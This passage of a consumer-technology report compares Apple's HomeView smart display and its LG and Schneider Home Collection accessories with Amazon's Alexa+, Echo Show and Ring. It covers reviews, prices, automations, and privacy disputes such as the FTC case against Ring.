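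The English-only assistant would also have limited European sales at first, since English is an official language in only two EU countries, Ireland and Malta. Apple will lose more sales to the dispute once Siri AI on HomeView speaks German and French. Until then, importing one makes little sense, and Thesis9 advises against it because the main features may not work and the warranty is unclear.

### What reviewers found in November

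Most of the reviews appeared on 12 November, the day before HomeView went on sale, after tests of about a week. Jacob Krol used two of them for eight days for TechRadar (*I lived with two Apple HomeViews for 8 days*). Mike Prospero of Tom's Guide used one for a week alongside an Amazon display. Horaczek of Popular Science and Snell, who runs the Apple site Six Colors, each kept one in the kitchen for about a week. Engadget's *Apple HomeView review* (Steele, 2026) also appeared on 12 November.

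| Reviewer | Liked | Disliked | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steele, Engadget | Design, screen, sound | Dependence on an iPhone or iPad; poor for video | 8.4 out of 10 |
| Krol, TechRadar | Clock faces, sound, FaceTime, a smarter Siri | Few outside apps; some slow answers from Siri | 4 out of 5 |
| Tuohy, The Verge | Runs a complex home but is simple to use | Clunky sign-in; messages left on screen | 7 out of 10 |
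| Prospero, Tom's Guide | Hardware, sound, links with the iPhone | Siri, customisation, few streaming apps | 2.5 out of 5 |
| Horaczek, Popular Science | Looks; easy to add to an Apple household | Useless with accessories that don't support Apple Home | Suits people committed to Apple |
| Snell, Six Colors | Fast, with a very good screen | Inflexible faces | "Here to stay" in his kitchen |

Nearly everyone liked the hardware. The low score from Tom's Guide came largely from a different idea of what a smart display is for. HomeView lacks video apps, which disappointed Prospero because he wanted something closer to a small television. Krol was glad that Apple hadn't made another entertainment screen. Prospero's review is more useful for a buyer who wants to watch programmes while cooking, and Steele also thought HomeView a poor choice for video.

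The software drew the most detailed criticism, some of it from people who like Apple's products. In *HomeView is simple, and that's a good thing*, written in October before he had tested the device, Snell (2026) recommended an article by Tuohy that praised its simplicity. After a week of use, he was less sure. He wanted to use HomeView as a control panel for his home, but the face meant for this could only turn his dimmable lights on at full brightness. To dim one, he had to open the Home app, find the light and swipe. HomeView showed widgets from his iPhone only in the small square size, and when he deleted the clock from some faces, he couldn't put it back.

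Gruber (2026) had a review unit for a little over a week but not much time to use it, so in *Jason Snell's HomeView Review* he described himself as closer to a casual user. He praised the hardware but compared the software to a "ransom letter" made of pieces cut from Apple's other systems. On a web page, for example, he could select text but not copy or share it. His wife and son set themselves up as recognised users, and then the family wondered what to do next. Their reaction may be more worrying for Apple than the unfinished details, because people who can't think of a use for a device soon stop looking at it.

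Chance Miller of 9to5Mac had the opposite experience. Voorhees reported that Miller also kept his HomeView in the kitchen and came to rely on it several times a day for timers, recipes, music, photos and questions to Siri. A cheap smart speaker can do most of these things, but it can't show photos, and recipes are easier to follow on a screen.

Krol found Siri AI much smarter than the old Siri and "genuinely useful", but some requests took longer than he liked. Prospero judged it less capable than Alexa+. Both could be right, because Krol was comparing it with the old Siri and Prospero with Amazon's assistant. Snell called HomeView fast and responsive, but he was contrasting it with the sluggish Google and Amazon displays he had owned. Touching a button needs no server, whereas a difficult question may have to go to Apple's computers and back, which could explain why Siri sometimes feels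 slower than the screen. A week in one person's kitchen can reveal an irritating habit, but it can't show how often the assistant gets things wrong across thousands of homes.

Other reviewers saw promise in HomeView but hesitated to recommend it. AppleInsider's *Apple HomeView review* (2026) concluded that the device needed to improve before the site would recommend it to everyone. The Canadian reviewer in MobileSyrup's *Apple HomeView looks like a smart hub, but fills a different niche* (2026) decided that it didn't suit their own needs, at least not yet. Brian Tong, who already had smart-home devices from Google and Amazon, found it hard to justify another one. Jewiss (2026) was more positive in the later *Apple HomeView Review*, published on 1 December. He thought that the device's many small conveniences together justified the price, despite flaws in the execution.

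Many of these reviewers write for Apple sites or already own several Apple products, so they tested HomeView under the conditions where it is likely to work best. Their complaints are therefore more informative than their praise, and their reviews are a poor guide for a family with old iPhones or devices from several brands.

Apple's public comments at the launch dealt mostly with other matters. Matthew Costello, its vice-president of hardware engineering, talked largely about the design in an interview with Krol. In October, Greg Joswiak, the head of marketing, had described HomeView as something the whole home shares that still feels "completely personal to each user". Tuohy's stray text messages cast doubt on that promise.

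The release notes for the launch software, version 27.2, mainly list HomeView's basic features, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares HomeView 27.2 Release Notes With List of Features* (2026). By 16 November Apple was already testing version 27.3 on the iPhone. Snell thought updates could fix much of what bothered him, and he is probably right about the dimmer, the missing clocks and the text that users can't copy. Apple could also close personal screens sooner and bring in more apps. But no update will add a microphone switch or make the screen wider, and Apple has little reason to make HomeView less dependent on the iPhone.

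## Doorbells, locks and thermostats in the Apple Home Collection

HomeView can control only accessories that support Apple Home. Thousands do, and many buyers find it hard to choose among them. To make choosing easier, Apple offers the Apple Home Collection, nine products that it designed with LG Electronics and Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment. The products carry the partners' names, but Apple presents them as "recommended products". Owners can control all nine from the Home app without a separate app or account.

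### The nine accessories

| Accessory | Maker | US price | Wireless | Preorders | Delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video Doorbell Wired | LG | $249.95 | Wi-Fi, Thread | 13 November | December |
| Floodlight Cam | LG | $399.95 | Wi-Fi, Thread | 13 November or later | December or later |
| Outdoor Cam Plug-In | LG | $299.95 | Wi-Fi, Thread | 13 November or later | December or later |
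| Indoor Cam Plug-In | LG | $199.95 | Wi-Fi, Thread | 13 November or later | December or later |
| Smart Deadbolt Lock | LG | $349.95 | Matter, Thread, Ultra Wideband | After 13 November | December or later |
| Smart Thermostat | LG | $199.95 | Matter, Thread | After 13 November | December or later |
| Temperature Sensor | LG | $39.95 | Matter, Thread | After 13 November | December or later |
| Smart Thermostat | Schneider | $199.95 | Matter, Thread | After 13 November | December or later |
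| Room Sensor | Schneider | $39.95 | Matter, Thread | After 13 November | December or later |

The prices come from Voorhees's *Apple Teams Up with LG Electronics and Schneider Electric* (2026). Only three of the nine products, the doorbell and two of LG's other cameras, went on preorder on 13 November, according to Holt's *Pre-orders for some Apple Home Collection devices will open November 13* (2026). AppleInsider's *First Apple Home Collection devices can now be ordered* (2026) reported that those three are due to ship in December. Apple hasn't given firm dates for the other six.

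The cameras and doorbell will be available in the US, Canada and the UK. The rest of the range, including the lock, will be available only in the US and Canada. Australia, New Zealand, India and Singapore have HomeView but will get none of these products.

The wireless standards are less certain than the prices. Schock's *Apple Home Collection* (2026) lists Thread for the whole range and Matter for the lock, thermostats and sensors. However, he produced this German report with AI tools from a HomeKit News article, and it wrongly states that Apple gave no prices. The cameras must also use Wi-Fi, because Thread carries too little data for video.

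If Schock is right that they support Matter, the lock, thermostats and sensors should also work with Alexa and Google Home. He concluded that buyers aren't tied to Apple. But Apple says the first pairing requires an iPhone with the latest software. Adding any Matter accessory to the Home app also requires an Apple hub. An Alexa household with no Apple devices would do better with another brand. The cameras use HomeKit Secure Video, Apple's own recording system, and Schock doesn't list Matter for them, so an Echo Show or a Nest Hub probably won't display the picture.

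### A visitor at the front door

Suppose that a friend rings the bell while the resident is cooking. The house has LG's doorbell and lock, and HomeView is its hub.

The doorbell's front camera films the visitor in 2.5K resolution, and a second camera underneath films any package on the ground in full HD. The doorbell sends an alert and live video over Wi-Fi to HomeView, which chimes and shows the video on its screen. Any HomePod in the house can also chime. As with other video doorbells, the resident can talk to the visitor, using HomeView's microphones and the doorbell's speaker.

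The resident then taps the lock on the screen or asks Siri to open it. HomeView passes the command to the lock, which opens. The lock also checks whether the door is shut and can alert residents if someone has tampered with it.

It is unclear what authorisation HomeView requires before it unlocks a door. Unlocking by tap is fairly safe without any authorisation, since anyone who can reach HomeView could also walk to the door and open it by hand. A spoken command is riskier because HomeView's speaker plays the visitor's voice during a doorbell conversation, so a stranger on the doorstep could try saying "Siri, unlock the front door". Apple could use HomeView's voice recognition to restrict the command to residents, or it could ask for confirmation on a phone. Owners should try the command from the doorstep before relying on voice unlocking.

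Authorisation is clearer for residents who arrive from outside, because they carry a home key, a digital key that they add to the Wallet app on an iPhone or Apple Watch. The lock uses Ultra Wideband, a short-range radio that can measure distance, to work out how close the device is and whether its owner is approaching. When the owner reaches the door, the lock checks the key and opens while the phone is still in a pocket. Residents can also tap the phone or watch on the lock, type a PIN or use a metal key in a hidden slot.

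Schock wondered whether the automatic unlocking would be reliable. It could respond too slowly, so that the owner has to wait a moment at the door or tap the phone, or it could unlock the house when someone is only walking past. His report also lists support for Aliro, a new industry standard for digital keys meant to let phones from other makers open the same lock. That would help a household where one partner has an Android phone.

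Most of this should still work if the internet connection fails. HomeView, the doorbell and the lock are all in the house, so the doorbell's picture and commands to the lock can travel over the home network. Schock reports that recording and locking continue locally. But the resident can't see the doorstep from the office, and Siri can't answer requests that need Apple's servers. A home key needs no internet because the phone and the lock communicate directly.

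A Wi-Fi failure is worse, because the doorbell can't send its picture to HomeView. It keeps recording to built-in storage, so the resident can find out later who came to the door. A power cut turns off HomeView and probably the wired doorbell, but the PIN pad and the home key should still open the lock if its batteries are charged.

### Where the video goes and what it costs

With HomeKit Secure Video, the home hub analyses camera footage locally to detect people, familiar faces, pets, vehicles and packages. It then encrypts the clips and uploads them to iCloud, where owners can review 10 days of events. Apple says neither it nor its partners can view the recordings.

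Apple Intelligence can also describe a clip in writing and search the footage for something like "a man with a ladder". It is less clear where this processing happens. If the descriptions need a larger AI model than the hub can run, the clips would have to go to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers.

The cameras require iCloud+, which many iPhone owners already pay for to store photos and backups, though Apple advertises that they need no separate subscription. The written descriptions and search require the $9.99-a-month plan, and MacRumors reported that iPhone users were unhappy about it. The $59.99 plan for five cameras works out to about $12 a month per camera, so a household with more cameras gets no discount. Apple calls the descriptions an extra on "eligible" plans, which implies that recording alone costs less.

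Some people worry more about the choice of LG than about the price. In *Apple Home Collection*, Tsai (2026) quotes John Gruber, who argues that cameras and locks require more trust than almost any other product. Gruber found LG an awkward partner because of a recent scandal over its televisions, which listened to sound in the room even in standby and tracked what people watched.

Encryption addresses much of this concern. LG gets no account through which to collect data, and it can't open the clips in iCloud. But a camera has to capture a picture before anything can encrypt it, so owners also have to trust the camera's software. Apple worked closely with LG on these products and may have checked that software thoroughly, though buyers can't verify this.

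The Indoor Cam tilts up when a resident checks on the house from elsewhere, then tilts back down and stops monitoring when the first member of the household comes home. This safeguard lets anyone in the room tell from the camera's angle whether it is monitoring.

### Heating by time, presence and sensor

The two thermostats cost the same. Apple says it offers both so buyers can choose the one that suits their home's other energy equipment. Buyers with no LG or Schneider equipment have little reason so far to choose one over the other.

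The simplest thermostat automation turns the heating down at eleven every night. A presence rule turns it down when the last person leaves. The Home app uses the location of residents' phones or other devices to detect this, so the rule can wrongly turn the heating down when the residents are out and a grandparent is babysitting.

A thermostat in a hallway measures the temperature there, but a bedroom at the back of the house may be much colder. A $39.95 sensor in that bedroom gives the hub a more useful reading, and a rule can turn the heating up when the room falls below 18 degrees. HomeView and the new HomePod mini can also provide temperature readings for such rules in the rooms where they are placed.

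Adaptive Temperature spares owners from writing some of these rules by adjusting the heating and cooling according to whether anyone is home and the sleep schedule on the owner's iPhone. Apple introduced the feature with iOS 26 in 2025, but no thermostat supported it until Aqara released its W200, according to 9to5Mac. In the US, the new thermostats can also move some heating and cooling to hours when cleaner energy is available.

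Siri AI could make automations much easier to create. The request "keep the baby's room at 20 degrees at night, unless we're away" already contains the trigger, the action and the exception, so the assistant would only have to turn it into a rule and read it back. It could help even more with troubleshooting, for example by explaining that the heating stayed off because a sensor had lost its connection.

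Apple doesn't list either ability on its Home app page. It says that Apple Intelligence summarises camera activity and finds clips, and that owners create automations in the app. Siri AI can change the temperature when someone asks, but people who want a lasting rule will probably have to build it themselves and work out what went wrong when it fails.

### What already works with other brands

Apple households can already get most of these functions without waiting for LG and Schneider. Apple's *Home Accessories* page lists dozens of compatible thermostats, including several from Ecobee and Honeywell. Apple Intelligence has been able to describe clips from existing HomeKit Secure Video cameras since iOS 27 came out in September.

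Hands-free unlocking isn't new either. 9to5Mac described Aqara's U400 as the first lock to combine a home key with Ultra Wideband. Schlage followed with the Sense Pro, which went on sale in the US and Canada at the end of June for $399, according to MacRumors' *Schlage Launching Sense Pro Door Lock With Hands-Free Unlocking via iPhone* (2026). LG's lock also unlocks hands-free and costs about $49 less. A HomeView owner could therefore reproduce the visitor example today with another company's doorbell and lock.

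Apple's own camera is further away. MacRumors' *Apple Planning AI Home Security Camera and Service for 2027* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Apple is designing a privacy-focused security camera that would work with a new home security service. The camera would use AI to monitor its surroundings instead of relying on video footage. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman later clarified that it is "completely separate" from the LG models. Apple hasn't announced the camera, and HomeView's history is a good reason to doubt the 2027 date.

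### What Apple gains and gives up by using partners

Gurman reported in November 2024, well before the LG partnership became public, that Apple had considered making its own accessories. The camera planned for 2027 suggests that Apple hasn't given up the idea. In the October announcement, Apple's Matthew Costello stressed that the collection lets people choose accessories "with confidence". That explains why Apple wants to endorse doorbells and locks, but not why it leaves other companies to make them.

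Apple may rely on partners partly because it has little of the knowledge these products require. A thermostat has to work with many kinds of furnaces, heat pumps and old wiring, and a deadbolt has to fit doors that its maker has never seen. Schneider has long experience with climate control, and LG makes a wide range of home appliances. After the HomePod's weak sales, Apple also has no large group of smart-home customers waiting to buy a thermostat. Partners let it offer nine products at once without building a business in each.

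Apple can still earn money from the collection. Each camera gives its owner a reason to subscribe to iCloud+, and each accessory makes a HomeView more useful and harder to replace with an Echo Show.

In return, Apple presumably gives up part of the profit on the hardware. It also depends on other companies' schedules, and HomeView went on sale weeks before the first accessories were due. If an LG lock jams or an LG camera leaks private footage, customers who bought it on Apple's recommendation will blame Apple too.

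Apple will probably learn less about HomeKit's bugs by working with LG and Schneider than it would if its own engineers were responsible for locks that failed to respond. Before the launch, when reports suggested that Apple would build accessories itself, a writer at 9to5Mac hoped that this would make the company "better aware of bugs" in HomeKit and lead to improvements for everyone. Working closely with the two manufacturers should still have some of that effect.

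### Whether a short list can widen the market

The day after the announcement, bemused Apple enthusiasts posted many comments asking why anyone would pay much more for accessories that seemed to do nothing extra. Lovejoy (2026), in *Why the Apple Home Collection will accelerate smart home adoption*, called this reaction a "bubble effect". He argued that many of his readers have used smart-home technology for more than a decade and easily forget how unusual that is.

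He has a point, because enthusiasts already know which cameras support HomeKit Secure Video and whether a lock needs Thread, but a first-time buyer faces a long catalogue of unfamiliar brands. A wrong choice can mean a wasted afternoon and a return. A list of nine products approved by Apple makes the choice much easier, even if a cheaper lock would do the same job.

Apple has also simplified installation. Setup starts when the owner brings an iPhone near the accessory. According to MacRumors, a leaker found signs that this might work before the accessory has power, which would let people pair a thermostat before wiring it to the wall. In the US, the security company ADT will install the devices for a fee through a partnership with Apple's shops.

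But the range has no bulbs, plugs, switches or blinds, so a beginner who wants the lights to come on at sunset still has to go through the long catalogue.

The stronger objection is that the Home app controls LG's lock in the same way as any other lock. A household might choose an accessory in an evening, but it uses the app and its automations for years. An LG badge would not have prevented the failures after the forced upgrade in February 2026, or given Snell a dimmer on HomeView's control panel.

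The automations are also fairly basic. The available triggers can turn on a lamp at sunset but can't support a rule such as "warm the study on days when I have a video call". An assistant with access to the owner's calendar could in principle handle that, but Apple hasn't presented Siri AI as a way to write such rules. Beginners are also the least able to find out why an automation has stopped working.

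Making these devices easier to buy may therefore bring in people who already want a doorbell or a lock but have put off choosing one. It does less for people who don't see what a smart home would do for them. The wider choice that came with Matter didn't bring Apple many new buyers either. Apple is now offering fewer choices and more guidance, and Lovejoy could be right that this suits ordinary buyers better. The clearest support for his view would be sales figures showing that many buyers had never owned a smart-home device.

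### The price of a basic Apple setup

The fixed basket for comparing Apple's prices with those of its rivals contains one smart display, one video doorbell, one thermostat and the first year of a camera subscription, all at US list prices before tax. It excludes installation and assumes the household already has a suitable phone.

| Item | Price |
| --- | --- |
| HomeView, counter version | $299.00 |
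| LG Video Doorbell Wired | $249.95 |
| LG or Schneider Smart Thermostat | $199.95 |
| iCloud+ for one camera with AI descriptions, 12 months at $9.99 | $119.88 |
| **Total for the first year** | **$868.78** |

This total assumes that Apple counts the doorbell's two lenses as one camera. A household that already pays for the $9.99 plan spends $748.90 more than it does now. One content with plain recording on a cheaper plan would pay between the two figures. The wall version of HomeView would cost more because of its mount.

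The basket doesn't include a lock, so the buyer can see and answer a visitor but has to walk to the door to let them in. Adding LG's deadbolt brings the first-year cost to $1,218.73.

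## Amazon: Alexa+, Echo Show and Ring

Amazon sells a competitor to every product in Apple's smart-home range. It makes the Echo speakers and displays, sells a thermostat under its own name, and owns Ring, the best-known American brand of video doorbell. It built this business by selling hardware at low prices for about a decade, and lost a great deal of money doing so.

### How Amazon filled the house with Echos

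The first Echo cost $199, too much for most people to want several. In 2016 Amazon added the small Echo Dot at $90, replaced it within months with a $50 version, and sold that in packs of six and twelve. Many households bought a second or third device, which widened Amazon's lead in devices.

Amazon also tried almost every form the product could take, including a wall clock and a microwave oven. It announced its first display, the Echo Show, in 2017, nine years before Apple's. Shortly before the announcement, Apple's Phil Schiller had said in an interview that screens would remain very important for voice assistants, and some observers took this as a hint that Apple was working on a home hub with a screen, according to Fortune (2017).

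Accessory makers found Alexa easy to support. From 2016, a company that already ran an app and a server for its light bulbs could connect that server to Amazon's without changing the bulbs. Until 2017, Apple required a special authentication chip in each HomeKit product, which added cost and delay, so cheap brands usually supported Alexa first. But with Amazon's method, each command had to travel from the Echo to Amazon's server, then to the bulb maker's server and back to the house, so an outage at either company could stop the lights from responding to Alexa.

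In 2018 Amazon bought Ring for a reported price of more than $1 billion, a few months after buying Blink, which makes cheaper cameras. Echo owners could now ask to see the front door on a screen, which gave Ring owners a reason to buy an Echo.

### What the cheap hardware cost

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024, citing internal documents, that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. That figure covers the Kindle, Fire TV and other devices as well as the Echo and Alexa. Business Insider reported that the division containing Alexa was on course to lose about $10 billion in 2022.

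Amazon's managers tolerated this partly because of how they measured a device's value. According to the Journal, they used "downstream impact", which credited a device with what its owner later spent elsewhere at Amazon. The idea is sound, but the effect is hard to estimate because an Echo owner who orders detergent might have ordered it anyway. If the Echo gets credit for that sale, a speaker sold at a loss can look profitable.

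Amazon can afford the experiment. The reported losses average about $5 billion a year, while Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $28.1 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, most of it from cloud computing. Despite this profit, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more cash than it took in over the 12 months to September, mainly because of its investment in AI, and a division that loses billions has to compete with data centres for money.

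Amazon has also been raising its prices. The 2023 Echo Show 8 cost $149.99, and the version announced in September 2025 cost $179.99. That is still well below HomeView's $299, but it departs from how Amazon priced the Dot.

### How Alexa+ differs from the old Alexa

The original Alexa matched each request to an "intent", such as setting a timer, that a developer had defined. The developer listed typical ways of asking for each intent, which had blanks, called slots, for details such as "ten minutes". Alexa turned speech into text, picked the closest intent, filled the slots and ran a fixed piece of software. This made it quick, and the same words nearly always produced the same result, but people had to learn which words worked.

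Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025. It replaced the matching with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can interpret sentences that no developer anticipated. Amazon (2026) says the models come from its own Nova family and the AI company Anthropic. Chain Store Age's *Amazon offers next-gen Alexa model as Prime perk, puts in wide release* reports that Alexa+ uses more than 70 language models, which run on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from many companies. A system with several models can send simple requests to a small, fast one and harder questions to a large one.

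A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to lock a door or book a table. At the launch, Amazon described groups of tools that it called "experts", each with the instructions and connections for one kind of task. Given the request "book us a table for four on Friday, and put the porch light on at seven", the model has to recognise two tasks. For the first, it passes the date and the number of people to a restaurant-booking service in the structured format that the service requires. For the second, it sends the smart-home tools an instruction specifying the lamp, action and time. It then reads the results and composes a spoken answer.

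For businesses that offer no such connection, Amazon demonstrated an assistant that could use a website as a person would, for example to find someone to repair an oven. Amazon's current list of tasks for the assistant includes ordering takeaway food, booking a ride and arranging home repairs.

Alexa+ can also retain context, so a conversation can continue over several days. Owners can email it a school timetable and have the dates added to the family calendar, or pair it with Ring cameras and ask for an alert when something unusual happens.

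Unlike Apple, Amazon can't search the messages on a person's iPhone, so people have to give Alexa+ the information themselves, as in the timetable example. This takes more effort, but it works from any phone, and a couple with one iPhone and one Android phone can put both their calendars in the same place. For them, Alexa+ may produce a fuller family calendar than HomeView does.

All but some of the earliest Echos can run Alexa+, because Amazon's servers do the demanding processing. Amazon could therefore give its new assistant to tens of millions of homes without selling them new devices, whereas owners of a first-generation HomePod mini need a new speaker to get Siri AI.

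### Price and use

Alexa+ spent about a year in early access before Amazon opened it to everyone in the US in February 2026. It costs $19.99 a month on its own and nothing extra for Prime members. People without Prime can try it free, but Engadget's *Alexa+ is now available nationwide* noted that this version is limited to text chat, so it can't replace the voice assistant on a smart speaker.

The $19.99 price of a separate Alexa+ subscription seems meant mainly to make Prime look cheap. Prime cost $14.99 a month, or $139 a year, when Alexa+ became widely available, and it also includes delivery and video. heise online's *Amazon* called the separate subscription a very bad deal and expected people to get the assistant through Prime.

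Prime members get unlimited use of Alexa+ for the whole household, whereas Siri AI has a daily allowance. A family with Prime therefore knows what it will pay for Alexa+, though Amazon could change those terms when it next raises the price of Prime.

Amazon says that "tens of millions" of people joined the early access programme, and that customers interact with Alexa+ more than twice as much as with its predecessor. The first figure includes any who tried it only for a day. The second is harder to interpret, because interactions would rise if people asked the follow-up questions that a conversational assistant invites, or repeated requests it had misunderstood. People who asked for early access were also keener than the average Echo owner.

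On Amazon's earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, executives said that shoppers who try Alexa+ join Prime at nearly 25% higher rates, according to Retail Dive (2026). That would be an increase from 4% to about 5%, for example. Alexa+ may not have caused the difference, since people who try it probably already shop at Amazon a lot. Amazon could find out by offering Alexa+ to a random group of customers and comparing them with the rest, and it may well have done so privately.

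More than 350 million shoppers used Alexa for Shopping in 12 months. This is a separate product, an assistant in Amazon's shop that replaced an earlier one called Rufus in May 2026, so the figure doesn't measure how many people talk to an Echo.

### Complaints about speed and reliability

A language model takes longer than simple command matching and can fail in new ways, such as choosing the wrong tool or answering a command with a paragraph of conversation. Kevin Roose, who tested Alexa+ for The New York Times in July 2025, enjoyed talking to it but found it worse than the old Alexa at some basic jobs. It once ignored his request to cancel an alarm, and for someone who mainly uses Alexa for such tasks, the ability to plan a holiday doesn't make up for that.

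When Amazon began moving Prime members to Alexa+ in early 2026, some disliked the new voice or the longer answers. At that time, they could return to the old assistant by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". Amazon has mostly responded to criticism by saying that the product is improving. It says feedback from early access helped shape the current version, and it still describes the assistant as early-stage.

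Some of Alexa's faults predate the new models. In *I've been a smart home user for 10 years*, Bhutani (2026) complains of routines, Amazon's name for automations, that "barely worked". He had similar trouble with Google's speakers and moved what he could to Home Assistant, free software that runs on a computer in the owner's house. This is one enthusiast's experience over years and several generations of equipment, but a routine that fails because a bulb maker's server is down will also fail under Alexa+.

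The Tom's Guide reviewer who used HomeView next to an Amazon display in November 2026 judged Siri AI the less capable assistant. Alexa+ may still be ahead of Apple, even if it has lost some of the old Alexa's reliability.

### The Echo Show range

The table lists the US launch prices of Amazon's main displays. Amazon often sells them for less, particularly around Prime Day and Christmas.

| Model | Introduced | Screen | Launch price | Main use |
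| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Echo Show 5 (3rd generation) | 2023 | 5.5 inches | $89.99 | Bedside table |
| Echo Hub | 2024 | 8 inches | $179.99 | Control panel on a wall |
| Echo Show 8 (4th generation) | 2025 | 8.7 inches | $179.99 | Kitchen counter |
| Echo Show 11 | 2025 | 11 inches | $219.99 | Kitchen counter |
| Echo Show 15 (2nd generation) | 2024 | 15.6 inches | $299.99 | Family screen on a wall |
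| Echo Show 21 | 2024 | 21 inches | $399.99 | Small television on a wall |

Someone with $300 can buy HomeView or a screen more than twice as wide with Amazon's Fire TV software built in. Digital Trends' *Echo Show 21 vs. Echo Show 10* describes the largest model as having a "massive" display and a powerful sound system. These larger screens are better for watching programmes in the kitchen, a use that HomeView's reviewers agreed it handles poorly.

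Bhutani liked the idea of the Echo Show 15 but found it far too big for a control panel, and he thought HomeView's small square would suit a hallway better. He wrote that Amazon had barely dabbled in wall-mounted displays, but he overlooked the Echo Hub. TechRadar's *Amazon Echo Hub vs Amazon Echo Show 8 (3rd gen)* describes the Hub as a slim, tablet-like wall panel with weaker sound than the third-generation Echo Show 8. The Hub has nearly the same role as a wall-mounted HomeView and costs about half as much as HomeView with Apple's cheapest mount. Bhutani wrote that HomeView's mount for Power over Ethernet, which carries power and data through one network cable, adds $130.

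### Advertising on the screen

An idle Echo Show rotates through photos, the weather, headlines and suggestions, and some of what appears is advertising. Bhutani wrote that he found the range hard to recommend because so much of the screen works as a "digital billboard". Kate Kozuch, who had owned several Echo Shows and given them up, wrote in Tom's Guide's *Apple's HomeView isn't reinventing smart displays* (2026) that HomeView might be the first smart display in years that she wanted in her kitchen. Both had lived with the Echo Show, but they wrote within a week of Apple's announcement and based their hopes for HomeView on a presentation.

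The complaints grew in the autumn of 2025, when owners reported full-screen ads between their family photos. Amazon said that advertising was a small part of the experience and helped customers discover things they might like. Owners could dismiss an ad and turn off many kinds of suggested content, but no setting removed all ads. Amazon has long sold an ad-free Kindle for about $20 more, but by the end of 2025 it had not offered a similar option for the Echo Show.

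Advertising is a large business for Amazon, although most of the ads appear in its shop's search results. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) put Amazon's advertising sales at $19.64 billion for the third quarter, up 11% from a year earlier. Amazon had reported 26% growth in the second quarter. The slowdown is probably smaller than it looks, because Amazon held Prime Day, its big summer sale, in the third quarter of 2025 but mostly in the second quarter of 2026.

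Amazon doesn't publish what it earns from Echo screens, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July 2025 that he saw a place for advertising in Alexa+ conversations. A sponsored answer would be harder to notice and dismiss than a sponsored picture.

Apple doesn't sell advertising on HomeView's idle screen. The counter version costs $119 more than an Echo Show 8, or about $24 a year over five years. Some buyers would gladly pay that to keep ads from appearing among their photos, though others won't notice the ads after the first week.

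### Ring at the front door

Ring brings Amazon monthly subscription fees, which the Echo never did. Without a subscription, a Ring doorbell shows live video and sends alerts but doesn't keep recordings. In 2025 the cheapest plan cost $4.99 a month for one camera. Owners needed the $19.99 plan, which covered all the cameras at one address, to get written descriptions of events similar to those in Apple's Home app.

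Bishop treated LG's cameras, doorbell and lock as Apple's challenge to Ring, much as HomeView is Apple's challenge to the Echo Show. Apple's best argument against Ring is privacy, because Ring has long faced disputes over who can see its customers' video.

The most serious privacy accusation against Ring came in May 2023, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said the company had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. According to the complaint, one employee viewed thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms in 2017, before Amazon bought Ring. The FTC also accused Ring of neglecting basic security, which helped hackers get into about 55,000 American customers' accounts. Some hackers used the cameras to speak to people in their homes, including children. Ring began requiring a second login step in 2020, after several of these attacks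 became public.

Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million, delete material derived from videos it should not have reviewed, and run a stricter privacy programme. It disputed the allegations and said it had dealt with the problems years earlier. The payment was tiny for Amazon. On the same day, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a separate government case accusing it of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings too long.

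Civil liberties groups have also criticized Ring's dealings with the police. For years, officers could ask residents for footage through Neighbors, Ring's app for sharing local alerts. Owners could refuse, but the groups objected to the police having such easy access to a network of private cameras. In July 2022 Amazon told Senator Edward Markey that it had also given police footage without the owner's consent 11 times that year, in what it considered emergencies. Ring withdrew the request tool in January 2024, then brought back a version of it in 2025 through Axon, a company that stores evidence for police forces.

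In October 2025 Ring announced a further partnership with Flock Safety, which runs networks of number-plate cameras for the police. In February 2026 Ring showed a Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party, a feature that uses neighbours' cameras to look for lost dogs. Many viewers wondered what else such a network could be used to find. Within days Ring and Flock cancelled their plan, before they had shared any customer's video. They said the work would take more time and money than expected.

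Ring's face recognition feature, Familiar Faces, arrived in the US in December 2025. It is off unless the owner turns it on, but visitors such as a postman or a neighbour's child have no say in that choice. Apple's cameras can also name familiar faces, so they raise the same consent problem, but Apple analyses the faces on a hub in the house, whereas Ring uses its servers.

Ring offers end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from viewing the video. Owners have to turn it on, and they then lose many features that need Ring's servers, including video on an Echo Show. They must therefore choose between the strongest privacy and the main convenience of using Ring and Echo together. Apple's system doesn't force that choice, but it offers fewer cameras, and buyers also have LG's record with televisions to consider.

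### HomeView beside an Echo Show 8

Soon after HomeView went on sale, Wilmot (2026) tested it against the fourth-generation Echo Show 8 for T3 in *Is Apple's HomeView better than the Amazon Echo Show 8?* She chose the Echo Show 8 as the closest competitor, although she thought HomeView was unlike anything else on the market. Two days later, in *HomeView vs. Echo Show*, Espósito (2026) similarly wrote for Engadget that both displays put an AI assistant in the home but work in different ways.

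Some of the differences are matters of specification, which a buyer can check without trusting anyone's taste.

| Category | HomeView | Echo Show 8 (4th generation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screen | 7 inches, square | 8.7 inches, widescreen |
| Assistant | Siri AI, with a daily allowance for demanding requests | Alexa+, unlimited with Prime |
| Phone needed for setup | Compatible iPhone or iPad | iPhone or Android phone |
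| Accessories | Those that support Apple Home, including Matter | Those that support Alexa, including Matter and Zigbee |
| Off button for microphones and camera | No | Yes |
| Advertising on the idle screen | No | Yes |
| Launch price | $299 | $179.99 |

A widescreen film is about seven and a half inches wide on the Echo Show and five inches wide on HomeView. The Echo Show's picture therefore has more than twice the area, a bigger difference than the screens' diagonal measurements suggest. Screen shape hardly matters for displaying a clock or a row of light switches.

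Reviewers praised HomeView's sound in the kitchen, but sound quality is still mostly a matter of judgement rather than measurement. RTINGS, a laboratory that tests electronics with a fixed method, compared two older speakers without screens in *Amazon Echo Gen 4 vs Apple HomePod mini*. The Echo produced deeper bass and understood speech better in a noisy room. These results can't be assumed to apply to the new displays, which have different speakers and microphones, but they show that Apple's reputation for audio doesn't guarantee that its devices will pick up a command over noise such as a running tap.

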